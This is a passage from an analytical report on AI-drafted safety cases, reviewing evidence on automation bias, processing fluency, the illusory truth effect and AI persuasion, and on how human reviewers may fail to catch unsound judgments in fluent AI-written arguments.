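Graydon and Lehman raise several objections to replication checks. The human examples were published before the models' training data ended, so a model might have repeated them. This objection applies to Sivakumar and colleagues, whose two reference cases came from papers published in 2016 and 2021. The examples were also small academic ones that lacked much of what real assurance requires, so it is doubtful that they were worth copying. Some researchers faulted a model for not producing the right number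 of defeaters, though nobody knows the right number.

The objection about training data doesn't apply to the Baidu study, because the researchers wrote the reference case for the study. However, the prompt supplied so much of the case's content that GPT-4o could reproduce much of it without having seen it in training.

**Comparative performance studies** tested which model or prompting method performed best. They usually judged the output by how well it matched a human original, so they share the weaknesses of replication checks. The top-ranked model can still be unfit for the job.

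Graydon and Lehman concluded that there was no evidence that language models' abilities extend to full safety arguments in any field. They expect the models to handle unusual cases poorly and to repeat problems in their training data, because the models reproduce patterns whether or not the underlying principles apply. In one of their examples, a Google search for safety cases for "PES" (presumably programmable electronic systems) returned an AI summary that mixed a passable definition of a safety case with advice on masks, gloves and full body suits, apparently because it treated PES as personal protective equipment.

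Their more lasting objection concerns people. If a model drafts the argument, the engineers who used to write it have to supervise instead. Supervising is a different task, and Graydon and Lehman say that nobody knows how well people do it. They went through the safety process and identified 14 questions about what a drafting tool might change. By topic, these are:

- **Design:** the design of the system, and people's oversight of that design.
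- **Evidence:** the quality of citations to evidence, whether a system's quirks prompt the use of different evidence, whether people notice counterevidence, and whether they seek more evidence when they need it or could get it.
- **The written argument:** the readability of the argument, the readability of its text, its familiarity to readers, whether it follows best practice, and whether it goes to the right depth.
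- **Assessment and cost:** whether people notice counterarguments, how they assess the argument, and the total cost of certification.

The question about quirks is closely related to sufficiency judgments. An engineer who has to find evidence for each claim may discover that the standard test doesn't suit this system. A reviewer who receives a finished draft sees the standard test cited where it normally would be, and may miss the mismatch. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on whether reviewers do miss more in this situation, but don't report any.

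They argue that thinking is the hard part of writing a safety argument, and that automating the typing won't save much. Worse, automation could make the thinking harder to do well and more tempting to cut short. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between people producing good cases because they struggle and producing them despite struggling. If the struggle makes the case good, a tool that removes it also removes some of the benefit, but if the struggle is only drudgery, the tool is a clear gain. The drafting studies can't distinguish these possibilities because they scored the documents, not what the people involved understood.

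Graydon and Lehman also ask what an AI tool should be compared with. The obvious baseline is unaided people, but another is engineers whose developer has given them a library of argument patterns or a checklist of defeaters. If the tool helps mainly because it has absorbed such patterns, these cheaper aids might provide much of the same help.

### Newer models and real documents

Models from late 2025 and early 2026 have improved on some of the weaknesses. In the Idaho comparison, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave the correct leakage limit. Sonnet 4.6 also described the logic the reactor protection system uses to shut the reactor down, and it cited the document and section for each technical detail. Accuracy results from GPT-4 and GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to newer models.

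The NASA verdict covered full safety arguments, however, and the Idaho team compared the newer models on a single descriptive section that requires little argument. A model can describe a cooling system correctly without being able to judge how much evidence is needed to show that it is adequate. Graydon and Lehman's questions about supervision also remain open, because the answers depend on people as well as models.

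Better drafts could make supervision harder. The GPT-4o chapter contained leftover instructions, first-person remarks and fragments of conversation between the tool's AI agents, so reviewers had plenty of signs that the text needed work. A cleaner draft with the same unexamined choices would have fewer of these signs.

Organisations that write safety documents can't always use the newest models either. In February 2026, the government cloud service that hosted the Idaho tool allowed only the GPT-4 series for generating text. GPT-4o was due to be retired there on 31 March and replaced by GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.2 had been available elsewhere since December.

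The Idaho chapter was a trial, not a submission for approval, but the laboratory's National Reactor Innovation Center, which ran the trial, plans to use the tool for safety documents at LOTUS, another of its reactor test facilities. It justifies this partly by the time the tool should save. The analysts who reviewed the chapter estimated that starting from the draft could cut the work by about half. Elsewhere, the same report describes this estimate as a "demonstrated" reduction that expert review has "validated". The word "demonstrated" implies that the evidence is sufficient, but an opinion about time saved is weaker evidence than a timed comparison. The report makes this judgment while recommending AI drafting for safety documents.

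The people who generated the chapter were not nuclear safety specialists. The report presents this as an advantage, and it does save specialists' time. But it also means that a limit or a scope can pass from the model's output into the draft without any specialist having chosen it. The reviewer is then the first qualified person to consider the choice, but may assume that another specialist already has.

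Readers often can't tell how much of a document a model wrote. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* states that any use of generative AI followed ethical guidelines and that the authors vetted the work thoroughly, but it doesn't specify whether a model drafted any of the text. That may be enough for a research paper, whose authors take responsibility for its contents. If a safety case used the same wording, a reviewer couldn't tell whether a person had chosen a threshold or only approved one that a model chose.

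## How reliance on automated advice lets errors through

A reviewer who has checked many AI-drafted arguments and found little wrong has a sensible reason to check the next one less carefully, because checking takes time. She will then be paying the least attention when a serious mistake appears. Psychologists have studied this pattern since the early 1990s, mostly in pilots and doctors. Their experiments usually involve an alarm or a suggested diagnosis, which is much simpler to accept or reject than a safety argument.

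### How an aid takes the place of a person's own search

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives a more detailed description of an experiment with the same design and error rates. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and the map never were.

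Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The unannounced events were therefore easy to notice, and since both groups had the same gauges, the students with the aid had presumably stopped watching the gauges as closely. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen.

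In the 1999 article, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events and those without it to 83.7. According to the abstract, the unaided students did better, but that was true of the events on which the aid failed. The aid gained students about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and lost them about six on the other twelve. At those rates, it would have lowered their total only if it had failed on more than about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in a safety review one missed hazard can matter more than a hundred correct references.

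Too much trust in machines doesn't fully explain such errors among Skitka's students. A student could know that the aid was imperfect and still act as though she no longer had to watch the gauges. On average, the students thought the aid had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%, though they gave these estimates after the session, when they had seen some of its failures. Within the aided group, those who thought more of the instructions were wrong followed fewer wrong ones. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

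Parasuraman and Manzey offer an explanation based on attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They reviewed research on automation bias and on complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less and less closely. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight experiment, the joystick needed constant attention, while the automated aid seemed to be taking care of the gauges. The explanation doesn't fit the experiment perfectly, because the aided students were no better at tracking the target with the joystick, even if they paid less attention to the gauges.

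Automation bias may affect a reviewer even when reading the safety case is her only task. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in single tasks too, including reading scans and heart traces. The studies here that are closest to office work concern prescribing and hiring. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students use simulated prescribing software. In the simpler scenarios that Jovchevski and colleagues report, omission errors rose by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% when the software's advice was wrong, compared with working without advice. *Check the box!*, a study of AI tools that preselect job applicants, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the tool's output.

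Verification does not always help. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* mentions a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people opened enough information to discover that the automation was wrong and still followed its advice. A log showing that a reviewer opened an appendix is therefore weak evidence that she tested the argument against it.

### Wrong advice to pilots and doctors

Experienced professionals make the same errors as students. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of the pilots shut down an engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other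 signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. People's descriptions of how they check automated advice are evidently a poor guide to whether they check it.

These flights had no comparison group, so they can't show how many pilots would have made the mistake without the display. Another simulation, Mosier and colleagues' 1992 study, had one. In that study, 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice to shut down the engine that was not on fire, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error.

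The medical experiments are closer to document review, since the doctor has time to look at the evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

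Even very experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the automated suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The figures were 24.8% and 81.3% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 19.8% and 79.7% for inexperienced ones. These gaps combine the help from a right suggestion with the harm from a wrong one, so the harm alone is probably smaller. A tool that was wrong in 30% of cases would also be a poor one.

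Studies don't consistently find that experience protects people from automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. Safety review has the further difficulty that few people have long experience of judging AI systems.

The best-known trial of AI explanations is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 paper by Jabbour and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. Clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed patients from written cases with help from an AI model. Stein (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that an accurate model raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points over their baseline, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model reduced the drop to 9.1 points,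 but this improvement was not statistically significant.

Clinicians in the trial did not use explanations to catch biased diagnoses. Because a safety argument consists largely of explanation, its reviewers may likewise fail to use the reasoning in a draft to catch a bad threshold. But the trial tested particular explanations from a diagnostic model that is now old, and the clinicians had no duty to criticise them, whereas finding faults in the explanation is most of a safety reviewer's work.

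Stein reports a similar loss in an earlier experiment with heart traces. Medical residents interpreted 57% correctly on their own and 48% when shown computer readings that the experimenters had deliberately made inaccurate. In a 2012 systematic review that Stein also cites, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt called automation bias a robust effect that appears across fields, even when people know that the system is imperfect and have contrary evidence available. In the controlled clinical studies that Stein draws together, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated guidance at rates of 6% to 11%.

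Automated advice can also improve accuracy. In a 2025 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, help from GPT-4 raised physicians' accuracy in assessing patients with chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another, without introducing demographic bias. GPT-4 was already an old model by then, so a current one might help more. However, these averages do not show how often the physicians accepted GPT-4's mistakes, and physicians could accept many of them and still be more accurate on average. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent language makes automation bias worse, but the studies it identified did not test this directly.

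People also reject good advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research by Dietvorst and colleagues on "algorithm aversion", people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms human judgment. A reviewer who once caught an absurd error in an AI-drafted case might challenge everything in the next one. That would waste time. It would also raise the organisation's average number of challenges, so anyone who looked only at that average would miss any over-reliance by other reviewers.

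### Over-reliance, under-reliance and leniency

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that the person rejects. Published figures often use a different denominator, which changes the rate.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI help. In 67 of the 560 estimates with help, the pathologist adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong. The published 7% rate of automation bias is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 include estimates for which the AI was right, so the chance of accepting wrong advice must have been higher than 7%. The difference between 38 and 29 could be due to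 chance.

Over-reliance can rise for two quite different reasons. The reviewer may have become worse at telling sound judgments from unsound ones, or she may tell them apart as well as ever but require more suspicion before she objects. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of unsound items that the reviewer challenges and *F* the share of sound items that she challenges. Her discrimination, *d′*, and her leniency, *c*, are

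*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who challenges sound and unsound items equally often has a *d′* of zero. A higher *c* means that she challenges less overall.

Suppose a reviewer examines the embedded judgments in AI-drafted safety cases during her first month with a drafting tool, and again a year later. The table gives invented results for the first month and for two ways she might have changed by then.

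| | First month | A year later, more lenient | A year later, worse at discriminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges to unsound items (*H*) | 70% | 45% | 45% |
| Challenges to sound items (*F*) | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Over-reliance (1 − *H*) | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| Under-reliance (*F*) | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 1.37 | 1.35 | 0.72 |
| Leniency (*c*) | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Over-reliance rises from 30% to 55% in both versions of the second year. In the middle column, her discrimination has barely changed, but she has become more reluctant to object. In the last column, her discrimination has roughly halved. An experiment that records only what people do with wrong advice cannot distinguish these cases, which call for different responses. A lenient reviewer could return to a stricter standard, but a reviewer who can no longer tell good judgments from bad ones needs better information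 or more skill. Telling her to object more would mostly produce needless objections.

Leniency can even look like an improvement. Suppose a safety case contains 100 embedded judgments, ten of them unsound. In her first month, the reviewer handles 79 correctly by challenging seven unsound judgments and accepting 72 sound ones. Once she is more lenient, she handles about 88 correctly because she raises far fewer needless challenges, but she misses 5.5 unsound judgments on average instead of three. That is 11.7 fewer needless challenges and 2.5 more missed unsound judgments, so her leniency is worthwhile only if missing an unsound judgment is less than about 4.7 times as bad as raising a needless challenge. In the review of a frontier model, a needless challenge might take the developer an afternoon, while a missed unsound judgment might leave a severe harm out of the case.

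These measures need a lot of data. If a reviewer judges 20 sound and 20 unsound items, the 95% margin of error on a *d′* of 1.37 is about 0.85, so her discrimination could halve without anyone being able to show it. The formulas also assume that her impressions of sound and unsound items follow normal distributions with equal variance.

A deeper problem for safety cases is that someone has to decide which items are unsound. In the flight experiment, the gauges showed which advice was wrong, but no instrument can show whether 20% is the right limit for a test of hacking skill. An experimenter could plant judgments that nearly every expert would reject, such as a scope that leaves out the system's main use, but would then learn little about the disputable judgments that make up much of a real case.

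### When deferring to a machine is a mistake

Accepting wrong advice can be reasonable. Suppose a question has two possible answers, an aid is right 95% of the time, a reviewer is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the aid is right about 83% of the time. A reviewer who always deferred to the aid would sometimes abandon a correct answer, but she would be right more often than if she always kept her own.

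Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person has taken in the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as an unjustified transfer of authority from the person to the machine.

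An anonymous referee objected that the strong form might not be a bias. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment may have been unsure of their own estimates, and someone who is unsure can reasonably defer to a system that has worked well for them. Perhaps nobody follows a machine while confident that it is wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well placed when it matches what the system can do, regardless of how confident users are in their own ability. They imagine a loan officer who judges, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes, but he defers because the system is usually accurate. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he has a specific reason to distrust the system in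 this case.

They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing how the stranger had behaved before. Among participants who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. The same kind of advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. This is better evidence for strong automation bias than the pathology experiment, because these participants had reached a firm view first. However, the experiment was a game with a stranger, and no participant had a professional duty to get the answer right.

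The loan officer example is convincing, but the reply's test for well-placed trust is weaker. Jovchevski and colleagues would judge trust by whether the resulting decisions were correct, after allowing for influences such as time pressure. Applied to a single decision, this test would count reasonable trust as a bias if the decision happened to turn out wrong. The test makes sense only over many decisions, and it needs a comparison with how well the person would have done alone.

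Their moral argument does not depend on settling this. They argue that organisations keep a person in charge of high-stakes decisions so that somebody weighs the reasons specific to each case. A person who answers "the system is usually right" has given a reason to trust the system in general, but none for this decision. They add that an operator who acts against her own judgment is not fully directing her own actions. Organisations can make this worse by requiring long justifications from anyone who departs from the system's recommendation, because disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing.

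Unlike the loan officer, safety reviewers can challenge a judgment without overruling it. In the arithmetic above, a reviewer who disagrees with the aid still has a 17% chance of being right. That may be too low to justify rejecting the draft, but it is easily high enough to justify asking the developer for its reasons, even when the reviewer reasonably believes the aid is probably right.

The strict definition of automation bias also leaves out part of the problem. Jovchevski and colleagues count a person as biased only if she could have found evidence against the automated output with reasonable effort. A draft that states a 20% limit without giving a reason may contain nothing that contradicts the limit. In that case, a reviewer who accepts the limit has failed to question it but has not ignored contrary evidence. If the limit is a bad one, accepting it is still over-reliance. The classic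 experiments offer only indirect evidence about this kind of over-reliance, because in all of them the contrary evidence was on the screen, in the image or in the patient's details.

### Whether slow review is safer

Pilots decide in seconds and doctors often in minutes, while a regulator can spend months on one safety case. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a 2026 conference paper on nuclear regulation, Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute considers whether the extra time helps. He discusses AI that helps the reviewer, for example by summarising evidence or checking that a submission meets the rules. When a safety case is AI-drafted, the party under review uses the AI, and a reviewer may be warier of a developer's tool than of her own.

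Stein identifies three protections in slow review. Reviewers who aren't under acute time pressure have less need for mental shortcuts. Several layers of review give several chances to catch an error. And a reviewer who has to justify her decision in writing must engage with the evidence, unless she copies the AI's reasoning into the record.

The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In one of two sets of experiments on gambles that Stein cites, time pressure made people more sensitive to framing when losses were possible but had little effect on choices between pure gains. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make the experts follow bad advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. Stein also mentions an editorial pointing out that the clinicians in the JAMA trial deferred to the AI without the usual time pressure of a clinic. Extra time may therefore limit the damage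 from automation bias without making it less common.

Reviews of frontier AI may not be very slow either. METR's review of one section of Anthropic's risk report took about seven weeks, and a developer's internal reviewers may have much less time.

Slow review also carries risks. The first is habituation, as reviewers gradually learn that the AI is nearly always right. Stein gives the example of an aid that is 95% accurate. If its errors are independent, a reviewer who carefully checks its first ten conclusions has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then reasonably conclude that checking is a waste of effort. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* makes the related point that greater accuracy increases automation bias, so users of a better tool are less able to catch the errors it still makes.

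Habituation is plausible, but the experiments are so short that they provide little evidence about it. The students in Skitka's experiment spent 67 minutes on the main task. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from AI-assisted nuclear review is limited because the practice is new, and he presents his analysis as an attempt to anticipate problems.

Over an even longer period, reviewers could lose their skills. If the AI does the routine checks, junior staff never learn to do them and senior staff forget how. The organisation could keep processing as many cases as before with fewer people able to recognise a bad one. This risk may be especially serious for AI safety cases, because the field has few experienced reviewers and newcomers would normally learn by doing the work that the tools take over.

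Responsibility can also be shared so widely that each reviewer assumes somebody else has checked the AI's work. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by comparing 48 students flying alone with 48 pairs, and the pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. However, the co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems as well as watch gauges, so they were more like busy colleagues than independent reviewers. A second reviewer with time and a separate brief might do better. Skitka's team later found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors.

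The value of layered review depends on how independent the layers are. If three successive reviewers each miss 30% of unsound judgments, as in the first column of the table, and their misses are independent, only 2.7% get past all three. If each reviewer has become lenient and misses 55%, still independently, about 17% get through, roughly six times as many. If all three read the same AI draft and overlook the same things, the second and third reviewers catch nothing more, and 55% get through.

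## How fluent writing affects scrutiny

The automation experiments used alarms and short recommendations, which had hardly any prose style. An AI-drafted safety case may consist largely of fluent prose, and fluent prose could make a reviewer less critical whether a person or an AI wrote it. Statements that are easy to read can feel truer, a long explanation can make a wrong answer more believable, and good writing can suggest that the author did careful work.

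In his 2025 slides, Bloomfield asked, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?" He called language models "articulate and persuasive, beguiling" and listed reduced scrutiny among the drawbacks of using them to find defeaters. These are one expert's impressions, and the experimental evidence comes mostly from people with no training in safety.

### Why easy text feels truer

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader takes in a text. The earliest experiments increased it by repeating statements. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked students to rate how certain they were that 60 plausible but obscure statements were true or false. The students did this in three sessions, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared in every session. They became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not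 they were, while their ratings of the other statements did not change. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Features other than repetition can also make text easier to process. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed 229 students statements of the form "City A is in Country B". The students judged more of them true when the text was blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, than when it was green, yellow or light blue. The difference was only about 0.13 standard deviations. Wording can have a similar effect. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which people judged aphorisms more accurate when they rhymed. Rhyme is closer to prose style than text colour is, but the result is still only indirect evidence about safety cases.

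The effect of repetition is larger. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished.

A rough calculation suggests what these numbers could mean in a review. A reviewer who normally challenges 70% of unsound judgments would challenge about 56% if every judgment seemed truer to her by 0.37 standard deviations, and about 65% if the shift were 0.13. This assumes that her impressions of a safety case vary in the same way as students' ratings of trivia, which is a guess.

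Safety cases often repeat claims. A limit of 20% may appear in the summary, the test report and the conclusion, and a language model can word it differently each time. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, and perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions. Rewording probably doesn't prevent this effect, since Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between statements repeated word for word and statements repeated in substance.

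The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first read a statement. It was 0.47 standard deviations when they only read the statement and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task with it, such as rating how interesting it was. When they had to judge its truth straight away, the effect was 0.10, and the confidence interval included zero. Some experiments suggest that this protection fades after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

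In Kelly's review procedure, a reviewer criticises claims only after identifying them and checking their form, so she may have read a threshold several times before she asks whether it is right. Although her job is to judge claims, this resembles the unrelated task more than the immediate judgment of truth made by the protected group. No study has tested this comparison.

### Longer explanations, stated doubt and sources

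A safety argument gives reasons for its claims, and both the length and the content of an explanation can sway readers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read a language model's explanations of its answers and estimate the chance that each answer was right. In the second of two experiments, they varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34.

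Longer explanations made readers more confident. The data were 25 times as probable if length affected confidence as if it did not. But readers got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would have rated the right one more highly 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Guessing would give 50%.

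Stated doubt strongly affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the explanation began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better than readers did, at 75% to 78% on the same measure, but the models' ordinary explanations did not convey this information. Readers' judgments improved when the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

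This remedy suits questions that have a correct answer, but it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be 60% confident that 20% is the right limit for a hacking test. The readers also knew little about most of the subjects, whereas a reviewer who knows the field can judge an explanation by more than its length. When the readers overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

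Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of a model's text change how much people rely on it. They gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions, along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Would ask a follow-up question when it was wrong |
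|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided. Adding explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link.

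An explanation cut the share of people who would ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer by more than half. This result, shown in the last column, may matter most for safety review, where asking the developer a question is often the best response to a doubtful judgment.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time. Visible contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but most people still accepted them. This comparison is weaker than the others because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other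 ways.

### Good prose as a sign of careful work

Careful prose has given reviewers weak evidence of careful work, because authors who understand their results can usually explain them precisely, and doing so takes time. A language model can now produce such prose for an author who hasn't understood the results or taken the time to explain them.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million scientific papers posted online between 2018 and June 2024. They used software to estimate which abstracts a language model had helped to write, and measured the complexity of the writing by the length of its sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. They found the same reversal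 in the scores that expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", but the reviewers still gave these papers lower scores. That is the best evidence here that experts can discount style. However, the data can't show whether the same papers would have scored even lower in plainer prose, or whether the reviewers recognized the weak science or just disliked text that sounded like a chatbot. The study is not causal, its detection software makes mistakes, and its papers predate current models.

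Complex writing is also harder to read, so this study is about a different kind of polish from the fluency experiments. A dense AI-drafted safety case might impress a reviewer because it sounds expert, while a simple one might feel true because it is easy to follow. Simplifying a dense draft could therefore make it sound less expert but feel more true.

Scientists who adopted language models posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive. Reviewers therefore have more to read, while fluent writing is becoming an unreliable sign of quality. Kusumegi and colleagues expect some reviewers to rely more on an author's reputation and institution. In safety review, that could mean trusting a safety case because a well-known developer submitted it.

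### Persuasion in conversation

Live conversations provide some of the strongest evidence that language models can be convincing. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first posted in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, and rated it again. The models moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues in advance, and four of them were world champions.

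The amount of information explains the difference better than confident wording does. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, but they averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

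Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. How much people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, also found that the number of claims predicted persuasion.

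A large safety case also contains more claims than a reviewer can check, but reviewing one is only loosely comparable to the conversations in the study. In conversation, a model can respond to each objection as it comes up, and these conversations ended if either side was inactive for four minutes. A reviewer can put a document down to look up a reference or ask a colleague. The participants were members of the public discussing political opinions, with no duty to look for faults. The researchers also instructed the models to persuade, which not every developer would do when requesting a safety case.

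Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline offers little reassurance about safety review, because a developer may release a model within weeks of the reviewer's approval.

### When fluent prose helps the reviewer

Readers who know that a machine wrote a text may rate it lower because of algorithm aversion, but they can still accept its conclusions. There is only weak evidence that this aversion makes them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In the cooperation game by Klingbeil and colleagues, participants were influenced more by advice labelled as AI-generated than by advice labelled as coming from an expert.

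Even when a label makes a reviewer suspicious, it applies to the whole document and doesn't help the reviewer find the one bad threshold among a hundred reasonable ones.

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent, valid argument is easier to understand than an incoherent one, so ease of reading is partly a legitimate sign of quality. Clear prose also makes some faults easier to find. Kim and colleagues studied contradictions in explanations of fewer than 180 words that needed no specialist knowledge, and they warn that contradictions may have little effect in long, complex text where readers can't easily spot them. A clear safety case might put two incompatible figures in the same table, where a reviewer could notice the conflict more easily than if a muddled one had placed them 80 pages apart under different names.

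People can also learn to distrust text that is easy to read. In one experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, a learning phase changed the relationship between ease and truth, and participants' usual tendency to judge easier statements as true then reversed. Reviewers of scientific papers might learn similar distrust from seeing many polished but weak submissions. Safety reviewers would learn more slowly, because they rarely find out whether a limit they accepted was sound.

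Readers may also discount the feeling of ease if they can tell where it comes from, a possibility *The Trajectory of Truth* raises about repeated statements. Leftover chatbot remarks like those in the Idaho nuclear draft would help them identify the source. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes a hypothesis that text seems especially true when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several harder passages. If so, an AI-written section among an engineer's rough notes might seem more credible than the same section in a uniformly smooth document.

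Fluent prose is therefore most likely to help reviewers who know the subject, judge each claim as they read it, and are looking for inconsistencies in the text. It is most likely to mislead reviewers who are reading to get oriented, have no independent view of the right answer, and must assess a judgment that nothing else in the text contradicts.

### Which judgments fluent prose should hide best

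None of these experiments varied the prose of a safety argument while keeping its judgments the same. Any ranking of embedded judgments by how well prose hides them is therefore inference. Contradictions should be among the hardest to hide, for the reasons above. An overconfident word such as "demonstrates" is at least visible, and a reviewer can ask what justifies it. A number stated in passing should be easier to miss. Consider two invented versions of the same test result:

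> Cyber tasks: 8/50. Limit 20%?? (copied from last year, ask Priya)

> The model solved 8 of 50 cyber tasks, comfortably within the 20% limit.

Neither version gives a reason for the limit. But the rough note shows that its author had doubts, and it includes where the number came from and whom to ask about it. A language model tidying the note could easily remove these details. The polished sentence also presents the score as the main point and the limit as background, so a reviewer checking it is likely to check whether the model solved 8 of 50 tasks.

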